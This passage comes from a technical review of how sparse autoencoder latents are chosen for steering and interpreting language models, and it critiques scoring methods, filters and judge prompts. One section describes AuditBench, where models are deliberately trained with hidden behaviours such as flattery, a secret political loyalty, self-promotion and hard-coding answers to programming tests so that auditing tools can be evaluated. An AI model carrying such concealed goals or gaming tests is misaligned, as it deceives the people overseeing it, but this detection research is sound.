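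Xie reports that every output steered with the mean-difference vector began with the word "fastjson", which is not valid JSON, so the scoring presumably excluded that word. When Xie added "fastjson" to the prompt instead of steering, the model did worse than with the vector, which suggests the vector does more than supply that word.

On the uppercase task, latent 14689, labeled as phrases about rules and restrictions in user agreements, reached 81.61 per cent, compared with 65.52 per cent for the mean-difference vector and 70.11 per cent for the written instruction. These figures are consistent with a test set of 87 prompts, on which the latent would have led the vector by 14 prompts, more than chance would usually produce. Xie suggests that the latent reflects formal text, which often uses capitals. User agreements often print their conditions in capitals, so the label may describe the subject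 of the texts while the latent responds partly to how they look.

For word inclusion, where the instruction asks the model to use a particular word, the method found no latents suitable for steering. The ten most active latents were nearly the same with and without the instruction, and their activations hardly changed. Xie concludes that no single latent strongly encodes this behaviour. The selection may instead have missed the relevant latents because each prompt named a different word. A latent for "cat" would be active only on the few prompts that asked for "cat", so its average activation over all prompts would be small.

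He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, got a better result by building each contrast set around a single keyword, such as "Sunday". They selected 15 latents and reported more than 30 per cent strict accuracy across their tasks, which included keyword inclusion.

### Are the shared latents useless?

Xie states that steering with latents 1828 and 717 does not improve results on JSON, and makes a similar claim about the shared latents in the uppercase task, but gives no steering scores for either. Both claims are plausible, since a latent that is equally active with and without an instruction probably doesn't cause the model to follow it, but they can't be confirmed without the scores.

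The only scores for a shared latent come from a task in which the model had to answer in exactly one, two, three or four sentences. The prompts already contained this instruction, and steering was applied in addition. Averaged over the four lengths, steering with the shared latent 7056 left accuracy at 60.5 per cent on one group of prompts and lowered it from 69.3 to 66.5 per cent on another. Steering with latent 2967, which appeared only with the instruction, raised the two averages to 62.2 and 74.4 per cent. These results agree in direction with Xie's claim, but each score seems to be based on only 43 or 44 prompts.

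### Arithmetic and the word "Since"

The arithmetic tests use GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with 1,319 test questions. The base versions of Gemma 2 often answer these with a bare number, and the aim of steering was to make them work through the steps. Steering at constant strength could make the model repeat one word, as in "Since Since Since", so Xie reduced the strength with each new token:

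$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{p}$$

Here $t$ counts the generated tokens from zero, $\omega$ sets the speed of the decay and $p$ its steepness. With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $p = 3$, the strength is 50 at $t = 2$ and 3.2 at $t = 8$. Most of the intervention therefore falls on the first few tokens.

Xie compared steering with adding a single word to the prompt. The words included "If" and "First", which the models used to begin their answers when steered with the mean-difference vector.

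| GSM8K accuracy, per cent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 5.76 | 22.37 |
| Mean-difference vector | 13.04 | 58.68 |
| Adding "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 16.38 | 58.15 |
| Single latent | 18.88 | 52.16 |
| Adding "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 18.43 | 51.55 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.30 | 69.68 |

On the smaller model, latent 15153 did better than the mean-difference vector, but it beat the word "Since" by only 0.45 percentage points, or about six questions. On the three other sets of arithmetic problems that Xie used, "Since" did slightly better than the latent. The latent's label is "mathematical expressions and relationships", and Neuronpedia's two other labels for it also concern equations. But if one ordinary word works about as well, the latent may work mainly by changing how the answer begins. An answer that opens with "Since" has to give a reason before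 it can give a number.

An answer counts as correct in these scores if the right number appears anywhere in the output, which favours longer answers because they contain more numbers. Under the stricter rule, which counts only the last number, latent 15153 scored 16.83 per cent and "Since" 16.38 per cent, so the comparison hardly changes.

### How Xie chose the single latent

The chosen latent wasn't always first in the ranking, although the abstract calls it the "most relevant" one, or "top-1". It ranked first for JSON and uppercase, but in the lowercase task, the second surviving latent did marginally better than the first. For arithmetic on Gemma 2 2B, latent 15153 ranked second, behind a latent for the beginnings of texts. For Gemma 2 9B, Xie used latent 6782, which ranked fourth, and notes that the top latent, 7007, performed worse. The paper gives no rule for picking these latents before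 seeing the steering results.

The steering settings raise a similar problem. In Xie's experiments with the decay, the best results for Gemma 2 9B were 52.16 per cent on GSM8K, with $p = 3$, and 70.80 per cent on another arithmetic set, with $p = 4$. The same two figures appear in the main results table. Although Xie set aside validation data, the paper seems to have reported the best of several settings on each test set, which would overstate the latent's effect.

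The paper also has no control with random latents. *REINS* (2026), which steers models towards refusing harmful requests, includes one by switching off the same number of randomly drawn latents for comparison. For Xie's tasks, the equivalent would be to add random decoder directions at the same strength. This control matters most for the latents with puzzling labels. Without it, it is hard to tell how many of the SAE's 16,384 latents would also have produced lowercase text.

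The formatting scores also don't measure the quality of the answers. Xie used constant steering for these tasks, the same method that produced repeated words in arithmetic. A model that just repeated one lowercase word could pass a check for lowercase letters. Xie's baseline was the mean-difference method from *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* by Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024). To measure quality, they had GPT-4o write five yes/no questions about each answer and then answer them. They also tested whether gains in accuracy were statistically significant. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) also reports a coherence score alongside accuracy on IFEval.

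Xie ran each experiment once. Because the model nearly always chose its most probable next token, repeating a run on the same prompts would probably change the results little. Splitting the prompts differently into training and test sets could change them more, particularly for individual languages, which had fewer than 30 training examples each.

### One latent or several

A single latent is a smaller intervention than the sets of 100 or more that Liu and colleagues tested. It is also easier to interpret, and it excludes any surface latents further down the list. But it will fail if the model spreads a behaviour over several latents, and *SAIF* offers some evidence that this happens. On French translation, Gemma 2 2B scored zero when the team steered it with either the top latent alone or a latent that responded to text about translation. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five latents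 and peaked with 15, when about 70 per cent of outputs followed the instruction at least partly and 25 per cent followed it fully. It then declined as the number of latents approached 30.

The 14th and 15th latents in that set had no visible connection with French. The tokens most associated with them included "here" and "NameInMap", yet accuracy was highest with both in the set, though *SAIF* doesn't report what each contributed. Xie found the same mismatch between label and effect in the lowercase task.

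The two studies' results may conflict less than they seem to. The *SAIF* team added each latent at its own average activation, so using 15 latents also steered the model more strongly than using one. In the formatting tasks, Xie used a strength of 200 for latents whose average activation was often between 20 and 45. A single latent might have done better in *SAIF* at a comparable strength, and part of the gain from 5 to 15 latents could come from the greater total strength.

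In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ranked candidate latents by how much their activation differed between prompts for step-by-step reasoning and prompts for a direct answer. They then steered with each candidate separately on training questions and kept those that helped. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with one latent at the first generated token raised GSM8K accuracy from 24.5 to 73.3 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent for the mean-difference vector. The most likely first token changed from numbers and symbols to "Let", much as Xie's latent behaved like "Since". One latent was enough for each of the two Llama models, but the team used five for each Qwen 3 model and ten for each Gemma 3 model.

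## Choosing the texts, the score and the statistical filters

A researcher can remove many surface latents before reading labels or steering by changing the contrast set, the score, or the list of latents eligible for ranking. The contrast set matters most, because if a cue word and a behaviour always occur together in it, no score or filter can separate their latents.

### Matched pairs

In a matched contrast set, each text in one half has a partner in the other half that differs from it in one respect only. Anything the partners share adds the same amount to both averages and cancels in the subtraction. Matching also reduces differences that arise by chance. If a latent's pooled activation has a standard deviation of $s$ between texts, and the activations of partners have a correlation of $\rho$, the difference between two halves of $n$ texts has a standard error of

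$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

For the comma latent in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.9 between partners lowers the standard error from 0.045 to 0.014. A comma latent with no real difference would then almost never outrank a backtracking latent that fires in half of its texts.

Sun and colleagues built pairs of this kind for their work on reward models. They had GPT-4.1 mini write questions with answers in Markdown, then strip the markup from each answer without changing the wording. They started with 1,000 pairs, dropped questions that were too similar, and used pattern matching to catch leftover markup. They kept 125 pairs each for code, mathematics, reasoning and conversation, and checked 50 pairs by hand. The two answers in a pair contain the same words in the same order, so a latent that activates differently on them must be responding to the markup or to something the model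 infers from it. Their lengths match only approximately, because the asterisks and number signs are tokens too.

For each pair $i$ and latent $j$, the team computed the difference $d_{ij}$ between the two mean activations. An ordinary ranking would use only the average of these differences, $\mu_j$. Their "strength-stability" score also takes account of how much the difference varies from pair to pair:

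$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar{\mu}_j}{\bar{\sigma}_j + \epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of $d_{ij}$, the bars mark quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all latents, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A latent that differs moderately in every pair can therefore outrank one that differs greatly in only a few. If $\epsilon$ is too small, a latent that rarely fires can score highly because it also varies very little. For example, a latent with a strength of 0.02 and a spread of 0.001 would score 20 if $\epsilon$ were zero, compared with 4 for a latent with a strength of 0.8 and a spread of 0.2. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the scores are 1.8 and 3.8, so the stronger latent ranks higher.

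The top latents in this ranking respond to markup such as bold markers, headings and code blocks, although this is often not clear from their labels. One latent, labelled "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", fires on the double asterisks around bold text, whether the text is about company staff or houses for sale. Searching the labels for "Markdown" to find and remove formatting latents would miss it.

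The number of pairs affects which latents are selected. With 50 pairs, only three of the top ten latents matched the ten selected with 500 pairs, and switching them off made the reward model worse overall. With 100 pairs, six matched. The gain on the hardest questions, where the wrong answer has the better formatting, was 1.4 points with 100 pairs and 9.2 with 500, although Sun and colleagues consider the results from the two comparable. Going from 500 pairs to 1,000 changed only one of the ten latents.

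The same Markdown pairs could serve as a screen in other studies. Someone studying honesty could also rank the latents on these pairs, then remove the top ones from the honesty ranking. The team used the same procedure to find and switch off latents for politeness, so it isn't limited to formatting. They didn't test it as a screen, but there is some evidence that the list of top latents would be stable. When they replaced the synthetic pairs with 500 pairs from an existing benchmark, seven of the top ten latents stayed the same.

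Matched pairs also improve a mean-difference vector, but they don't make it safe to use. Sun and colleagues subtracted the vector for Markdown from the activations at each layer, and average accuracy fell to between 47.6 and 59.5 per cent, where guessing gives 50. They attribute this to raw activations mixing format with content. The subtraction may also have been too strong. On two of the six models, accuracy rose above 80 per cent on the hardest questions and fell to about 20 per cent on the easy ones, where the right answer usually has the better formatting, so these models had begun to prefer plain text. But overcorrection doesn't explain why their accuracy also fell, from about 74 per cent to 54, on questions where both answers had the same format.

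For a behaviour such as backtracking, the two texts in a pair can't contain the same words, because a change of course changes what the text says. A researcher can still balance a cue word such as "wait" by including it in half of the texts on each side. A latent that responds only to "wait" then fires equally often on both sides, so its difference is zero. Such a set needs texts like the two sentences from Wang and colleagues, one about a blocked route and one asking someone to wait by the entrance, which are rare in ordinary data. However, the researcher has to think of each cue in advance, and balancing "wait" doesn't balance "actually" or "let me try".

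### Splitting reasoning into words and symbols

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tried to cancel punctuation and connecting words by comparing two versions of the same solution. For each of 100 mathematics problems, they had GPT-4.1 describe the solution in words without any formulas, and separately write out the calculations without any words. They averaged each latent's activation over the tokens of each version, took the absolute difference, and averaged the result over the problems:

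$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\left|\alpha_j^{x_p} - \alpha_j^{y_p}\right|$$

Here $x_p$ is the verbal version of problem $p$, $y_p$ is the symbolic version, and $N$ is 100. In the examples from a Llama model trained for reasoning, two latents for commas were about equally active in both versions, so their activations nearly cancelled out. A latent for statements about how variables are related was much more active in the verbal version, and one for numeric expressions was much more active in the symbolic version.

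Connecting words don't cancel in the same way. Li and colleagues ask for words such as "therefore", "but", "however" and "wait" as much as possible in the prompt for the verbal version, and rule out text altogether in the prompt for the symbolic version, so the latents for these words will differ between the versions by design. How much they differ is unclear, because the sample answer in the verbal prompt contains none of the four words, and GPT-4.1 may have followed the sample rather than the instruction.

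The split may also cancel the latents it was meant to find. Both versions solve the same problem, so a latent for a reasoning step that is active in both would cancel out along with the latents for commas. The remaining latents distinguish prose from formulas, and because of the absolute value, they include latents for digits and equals signs.

Steering gives only weak support for the method. Steering with one latent from the ranking raised accuracy on a sample of 300 GSM8K questions by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points on three models, or seven to nine questions. The team used the same sample to look for good latents and settings, so the search could have produced gains of this size. One of the three latents they recommend for Gemma 2 9B has a label about cell biology.

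### Comparing scores

A different score can lower punctuation latents in the ranking even when the texts stay the same. In the three-latent example, maximum pooling reduces the comma latent's activation difference to 0, but it still ranks the "wait" latent (20) above the backtracking latent (15).

Cohen's d removes the dependence on each latent's scale by dividing the difference by the standard deviation within the halves:

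$$d_j = \frac{\bar{a}_j^{+} - \bar{a}_j^{-}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n^{+}-1)(s_j^{+})^2 + (n^{-}-1)(s_j^{-})^2}{n^{+}+n^{-}-2}}$$

The plus and minus signs mark the two halves, $\bar{a}_j$ is the average pooled activation of latent $j$, $s_j$ is its standard deviation and $n$ is the number of texts. This score helps even under mean pooling. The comma latent's difference and standard deviation are both 0.32, so its d is 1. The backtracking latent that fires in only half of its texts has a difference of 0.075, but its d is about 1.4, so it ranks higher.

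For a latent with pooled activations $a_j^{+}$ and $a_j^{-}$ on a random text from each half, the AUC, with ties counted as half, is

$$\text{AUC}_j = P(a_j^{+} > a_j^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_j^{+} = a_j^{-})$$

Ma and colleagues print this formula without the second term. This makes a large difference for latents because most are zero on most texts. A latent that fires on 40 per cent of the texts in one half and none in the other has an AUC of 0.7 with the term but 0.4 without it, which would look worse than guessing.

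They also use a frequency ratio, which compares the shares of texts, $f_j^{+}$ and $f_j^{-}$, on which the latent's maximum exceeds a threshold:

$$\text{ratio}_j = \frac{f_j^{+} + 0.01}{f_j^{-} + 0.01}$$

Mutual information is a further option. It measures how much knowing whether a latent fired reduces uncertainty about which half a text came from:

$$I_j = \sum_{a,\,y} p(a,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

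Here $a$ is 1 if the latent fired on the text and 0 if it didn't, and $y$ is the half the text belongs to. If the halves are the same size, the result ranges from 0 to 1 bit.

In the original example, the "wait" and backtracking latents each fire in every text of one half and none of the other, so apart from the activation difference, all these scores rate them equally. More realistically, the "wait" latent might fire in 80 per cent of the backtracking texts and 5 per cent of the others, and the backtracking latent in 70 and 2 per cent. If their maximum activations are still 20 and 15 when they fire, the scores are:

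| Score, with maximum pooling | Comma | "Wait" | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | 0 | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| Cohen's d | 0 | 2.33 | 2.01 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Frequency ratio | 1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

All five scores rank the comma latent last. Only the frequency ratio ranks the backtracking latent first, because it depends heavily on how rarely a latent fires in the other half of the texts. For the same reason, it gives high scores to very narrow latents. A latent that fires in 15 per cent of the backtracking texts and never elsewhere has a ratio of 16, above the "wait" latent, although it misses most of the behaviour. With slightly different percentages, the other scores would also rank the latents differently, since none of them takes into account what made a latent fire.

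Ma and colleagues compared three of these scores on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. When they inserted a few tokens into unrelated text, 90 of the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d responded, as did 95 of the top 100 by AUC and 96 of the top 100 by frequency ratio. The three lists overlapped considerably, partly because every latent had to pass the same minimum d, minimum AUC and significance test before ranking.

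Changing the texts had a much larger effect. The team ranked one layer's latents by Cohen's d, first on mathematics problems and then on general questions, and the two top-100 lists shared only 16 latents. Across six combinations of model and layer, the overlap ranged from 11 to 32. Keeping only the latents on both lists is a simple and strict filter, but those that remain aren't necessarily relevant. When the team examined shared latents that had not responded to inserted tokens, they found only surface patterns such as mathematical notation and formal phrasing.

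### Density and beginning-of-sequence filters

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, apply two filters before top-k selection. They remove latents that fire on more than one token in a hundred (an activation density above 0.01), because these tended to dominate the activation differences. They also remove latents whose strongest activation falls on the beginning-of-sequence token, because these often introduced artifacts into the generated text. They then keep between one and eight latents and use a linear approximation of how steering changes latent activations to compute a vector that should activate the chosen latents with few side effects.

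The method was tested on nine goals, such as making the model express anger, love or belief in a conspiracy. For each goal, a language-model judge rated 100 short completions for behaviour and coherence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the product of the two ratings.

| Average score over nine goals | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.2201 | 0.2729 |
| One hand-picked latent, decoder direction | 0.1404 | 0.2267 |
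| The same latent, with the linear approximation | 0.3650 | 0.3467 |
| Filtered latents, with the linear approximation | 0.4702 | 0.3979 |

No comparison in the paper isolates the filters, and Soo and colleagues acknowledge that measuring their effect is hard. The large gap between the first and last rows also includes the effect of the linear approximation. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the gap is 0.105 on the smaller model and 0.051 on the larger one. That gap still reflects both the filters and the use of several latents, whose number the team chose separately for each goal. Chance also affects the scores. For anger on the larger model, both methods produced the same vector but scored 0.2356 and 0.2116.

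Some surface latents still pass the filters. For praise on the smaller model, the highest-ranked latent after filtering was for "sentence starters and transitional phrases", well ahead of the one for positive feedback. For love, a latent for conjunctions ranked fourth and one for forms of the verb "to be" ranked ninth. For conspiracy theories on the larger model, a latent for the word "the" ranked fifth because the ten sentences about conspiracies contain "the" eleven times, while the ten ordinary sentences used for contrast contain it twice. Balancing the number of uses of "the" between the two sets would probably have removed the latent. The density filter didn't remove it, presumably because the latent fires on only some instances of "the".

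In the three-latent example, the density filter removes the comma latent, which fires on about 10 per cent of tokens, but keeps the "wait" latent, because the word is rare. It would also have kept two latents labelled as punctuation, the full-stop detector in *ContextBench* and Xie's latent 16364, because each fires on at most 0.5 per cent of tokens. Lowering the threshold far enough to remove these two would also remove task-relevant latents for common behaviours.

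The filter can also delete dense latents that matter. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* identifies some whose activation varies with the token's position in the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. The sentence and paragraph latents are prominent before layer 10, while the whole-text latents occur throughout the model. A model needs this information at every token, for instance to predict when a sentence will end. In a study of how a model keeps to a length limit, a density filter could remove the latents the researcher was looking for.

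Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, provide some indirect evidence that frequent latents are useful. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M with a method that produced up to two or three times as many frequent latents (those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens) as a standard SAE. For each concept, they then built classifiers from the five latents with the largest activation differences. Classifiers from some of the new SAEs did better than those from a standard one, but the test doesn't show whether the frequent latents were responsible, or whether the classifiers relied on meaning or wording.

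A less drastic way to handle the beginning-of-sequence token is to leave it out of the pooling, as Sun and colleagues did. One of the latents that Soo and colleagues list responds to both that token and newlines. Their filter deletes it, whereas leaving out the token would keep the latent's activation on newlines, which could matter in a study of layout. However, if the latent's decoder direction disrupts the generated text, only deleting the latent from the steering set will help.

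### Token concentration, entropy and stop-word lists

Density measures how often a latent fires but not on which tokens. Ma and colleagues measure the second property with token concentration, the share of a latent's activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens:

$$C_j = \frac{\sum_{t \in T_j} A_j(t)}{\sum_{t} A_j(t)}$$

Here $A_j(t)$ is the latent's total activation over all occurrences of token $t$, and $T_j$ contains the 30 tokens with the highest mean activation. They also report normalised entropy, which in its usual form is

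$$H_j = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{t} p_j(t)\ln p_j(t), \qquad p_j(t) = \frac{A_j(t)}{\sum_{t'}A_j(t')}$$

where $n$ is the number of distinct tokens. It is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 1 if it is spread evenly. The comma and "wait" latents both have a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0, so these measures catch a rare cue word that a density filter would keep. A backtracking latent passes if its activation is spread over many words.

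Ma and colleagues use the two measures to describe latents and choose layers, rather than to filter latents. In Gemma 3 4B, latents in the middle layers depended least on particular tokens. Even in the middle and late layers they selected, between 30 and 78 of the top 100 latents had a concentration above 0.5, so removing latents above that value would shorten the lists considerably.

It would also miss many surface latents. The 30 tokens are the ones with the highest mean activation, which may not be the ones that contribute the most in total. Suppose a latent has an activation of 20 on 30 rare tokens that occur five times each, and an activation of 8 on 1,000 commas. Commas account for 8,000 of its 11,000 units of activation, but the comma isn't among the 30 tokens, so the latent's concentration is only 0.27.

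The token injection results also suggest caution. In five of the seven model-layer combinations in the main experiments, the dataset whose top latents had the higher average concentration had fewer latents that responded to inserted tokens. One likely reason is that a latent that responds to any of several hundred words has low concentration, but inserting three of those words is enough to activate it.

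Oozeer and colleagues compute entropy over the positions in a batch of text instead of over the vocabulary. By their measure, a latent that fires equally on 1,000 commas has high entropy, even though the comma is the only token it fires on. A researcher who borrows an entropy threshold from another paper needs to check which definition that paper uses.

None of these methods compares latents with a stop-word list, but such a filter would be easy to build. For a list $L$ of stop words and punctuation marks, the researcher would compute the share of each latent's activation that falls on the list, using a general corpus:

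$$S_j = \frac{\sum_{t \in L} A_j(t)}{\sum_{t} A_j(t)}$$

The stop-word list has to include every form of a word that the model treats as a separate token, such as "the", "The" and "the" with a space in front. Standard lists usually contain "but" and leave out "wait", so cue words for the behaviour need a separate list.

Deleting every latent with a high $S_j$ could remove useful ones, because the vector at a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence. A latent that fires only on full stops after false statements would have an $S_j$ of 1, but it could be the one a study of honesty needs. To help catch such cases, we can take the listed tokens that activate a latent at least once and measure the share of their occurrences on which it fires. For the comma latent this share is close to 1, so it can be deleted. For the false-statement latent it might be 0.02, which would mean that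 its firing depends on context and that its examples should be read before it is deleted. A latent for "the" in legal contracts would also have a low share, so a low share doesn't show that a latent is relevant to the task.

### Controlling false discoveries

With tens of thousands of latents, some will differ between the halves by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with a statistical method called knockoffs. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection to the texts' labels. If the original latent predicts the labels no better than its knockoff, there is no reason to keep that latent.

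The experiment used 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and an SAE with 32,768 latents for the small model Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, made a knockoff of each, and trained one classifier on all 1,024. For latent $j$ with weight $\beta_j$, whose knockoff has weight $\tilde{\beta}_j$, the test statistic is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

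The method selects every latent with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q$$

This works because a latent with no real association is equally likely to have a positive or a negative $W_j$. The number of latents below $-\tau$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones lie above $\tau$. With $q = 0.1$, on average no more than 10 per cent of the selected latents should be false discoveries. The threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents, so at most 11 latents had a $W_j$ of $-0.158$ or below.

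The procedure removes chance differences but not real differences in wording. If positive reviews contain more exclamation marks, a latent for exclamation marks counts as a true discovery. The first step may favour surface latents because it ranks by average activation. Enkhbayar identifies the ten strongest latents only by number and does not say what they respond to. Seven of them were active on more than half of the inputs. The 129 selected latents ranged from rare to common, which Enkhbayar takes as an argument against filtering by activation.

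The guarantee also depends on knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but many latents are exactly zero on most inputs, and a normally distributed copy is almost never zero. The 10 per cent limit is therefore approximate. The result also does not show that the other 383 latents are noise, although the paper concludes that they are. The classifier may give weight to only one of several latents that carry the same information, and a real but weak association may not reach the threshold.

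### Denoising a mean-difference vector

An SAE can also filter the raw activations used to compute a steering vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) rank latents by the absolute value of the activation difference and keep the top $k$. They set all other latents to zero, decode the result, and add back the part of the original activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. They then compute a steering vector from these cleaned activations, either as a mean difference or from the weights of a linear classifier.

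For the mean difference, a short calculation shows what the cleaning does. If $r$ is the difference between the two halves in the part that the SAE can't reconstruct, the original and cleaned vectors are

$$v = \sum_{j}\Delta_j\, d_j + r, \qquad v_{\text{clean}} = \sum_{j \in \text{top }k}\Delta_j\, d_j + r$$

where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. Cleaning therefore removes only latents with small activation differences. A surface latent with a large difference stays in the vector at full strength. In the three-latent example with mean pooling, keeping the top two would remove backtracking and leave commas and "wait".

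The approach could still help if thousands of small chance differences add up to a substantial disturbance. Zhao and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, using 50 prompts for each. Their success rate is the increase in the share of answers that match the desired behaviour. The best value of $k$ beat the ordinary mean-difference vector on five of the six behaviours, but this value differed between behaviours. They report results for all four values on the same prompts.

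The results are less favourable to cleaning when $k$ is held fixed. Over all 300 prompts, the ordinary mean-difference vector produced a net gain of 59 matching answers, and the cleaned vectors produced net gains of 70, 65, 57 and 69 with $k$ at 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000. For the vectors from a linear classifier, cleaning reduced the net gain at every value of $k$, from 52 to between 37 and 49.

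## Checking what a latent means with labels and language-model judges

Scores and density filters shorten the list of latents, but someone still has to find out what the remaining ones respond to. Reading examples for tens of thousands of latents takes too long, so several teams have a language model read the latents' labels or examples and sort them into semantic latents, which respond to meaning, and surface latents. This removes many punctuation latents with little effort, but it may also remove latents that matter, because language models often gather information about a sentence or conversation at its punctuation marks.

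### How a latent gets its label

A language model usually labels a latent by reading the passages in a large corpus where the latent is most active. Some teams then test the label by asking a model to use it to predict where the latent will be active in new text.

A label based on a latent's top passages reflects only its strongest activations. A latent that fires on 0.4 per cent of tokens fires 40,000 times in a corpus of 10 million tokens, so its top 20 passages represent 0.05 per cent of its activity. If the latent responds most strongly to one phrase and more weakly to a broader idea, the label will probably describe the phrase.

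Labels for punctuation latents are usually easy to spot. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several under the heading "Punctuations". One covers "sentence-final periods", and another covers commas, full stops, brackets, dashes, section breaks and short function words. A third covers full stops, newlines and the words "to" and "even", often in instructional or medical text. The reference to instructional or medical text suggests that this latent depends on context as well as punctuation, but a judge screening out punctuation latents would probably still reject it.

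Labels can also be wrong or missing, and they can contradict each other, as they did for the latent that made Gemma 2 write in lowercase. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found so many empty and incorrect descriptions on Neuronpedia that they generated new ones from the example passages.

### Three filters and their rules

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a test for tools that look for hidden behaviours in language models. The team trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and had an AI agent investigate them. One of the agent's optional tools listed SAE latents by running the model on 50 fixed prompts and taking the 50 most active latents at every token, without using a contrast set. Such a list is bound to contain many surface latents, so the team had Claude Haiku 4.5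 filter it in two steps.

In the first step, the judge reads the labels of the latents active on a token and returns the ones about a specific meaning, intent or topic. The prompt tells it to "be very aggressive - when in doubt, exclude". The exclusions cover:

- punctuation, formatting, code syntax and dates
- single words and parts of words
- sentence boundaries, transitions and linking words
- generic instructions and generic assistant behaviour
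- latents about jailbreaking or testing in general
- latents without a meaningful label

The judge keeps latents for named people and places, concrete subjects, goals, strategic behaviour and anything surprising or concerning.

In the second step, the judge scores how well the latents at each token position fit a common theme, from 0 to 1, and the tool drops positions below 0.4. In the judge's prompt, a score up to 0.3 means the latents are mostly generic, 0.4 to 0.6 means they share a weak theme, and 0.9 or more means at least 85 per cent of them belong to the theme. The team tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on 12 of the models and measured how often the remaining latents gave useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Lower thresholds let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many positions. The comparison varied only the threshold, so it doesn't show how much the first step helped.

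Even with both filters, the SAE tool gave the agent little benefit overall. The main exception was a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the tool and in 8 of 16 with it, after seeing latents about AI governance and criticism of government. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. The model was one of the 12 on which the team had tuned the threshold, so the result may overstate how well the filter works.

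The exclusions may also have removed latents the agent needed. Both prompts reject latents about how the assistant communicates or behaves in general, but some of the hidden behaviours are of this kind, such as promoting itself or becoming more peppy as a conversation goes on. One useful latent that passed the filter was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". It was closely related to its model's hidden behaviour of hard-coding the answers to programming tests, but the agents did not follow it up. A slightly stricter judge might have discarded this latent as formatting.

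Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, have a language-model judge give each latent two scores instead of a yes or no. They study crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but read several layers of a model at once. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives a latent's most activating tokens and up to two passages, with 80 characters of context on each side of the token. It scores how far the tokens share a meaning and how far they share a form. A latent counts as semantic if its semantic score is above 0.7 and its surface score is below 0.3, and as surface if the reverse holds.

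Latents that meet neither condition stay unclassified. In a standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, the judge classified 405 of 16,384 latents as semantic and 6,624 as surface, leaving 57 per cent unclassified. This is reasonable for ambiguous latents, but a researcher who keeps only the semantic latents discards all the unclassified ones. Demou and colleagues warn that inexpensive judges can be unreliable at this task, for example when words share both a grammatical role and a meaning.

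A latent can be semantic in this sense without being relevant to the task. The prompt gives US states and words for negative emotions as examples of semantic categories, so a latent can pass by responding to a list of related words, whatever the sentence is about. A latent for "wait", "actually" and "hold on" might well pass as a latent for reconsidering. A latent for "wait" alone would be more likely to fail under the *AuditBench* prompt, which excludes single words.

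Castillo and colleagues instead used SAE latents as control signals while training a new language model, so they needed a large set with clear meanings. They started from 65,536 latents for Gemma 3 4B and had GPT-5.6 Luna review each latent's Neuronpedia entry, including its description, example passages and activation statistics. They also removed latents that were active in fewer than 0.001 per cent of text segments or in more than half of them. This left 16,261 latents, about a quarter.

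The team checked 150 latents by hand and agreed with the judge on about 80 per cent. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 73 to 86 per cent. If most latents are poor, 80 per cent agreement is also weak evidence that the judge can tell good latents from bad. For example, if a human would keep a quarter of the latents, a judge that rejected all of them would agree with the human 75 per cent of the time.

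The paper doesn't say how many of the disagreements were latents that the judge kept and a human would have rejected. If half were, they would make up 10 per cent of all latents but 40 per cent of those kept. After the team merged latents with similar descriptions, a 128-token segment still activated 423 groups on average, most of them generic. The team then chose the groups that best covered the corpus, with a limit of 100 active groups per segment.

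### Why labels lean towards surface patterns

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that labels based on top-activating text have a "frequency bias". Their argument uses a simple model of writing, in which a text has a topic vector that drifts slightly with each word:

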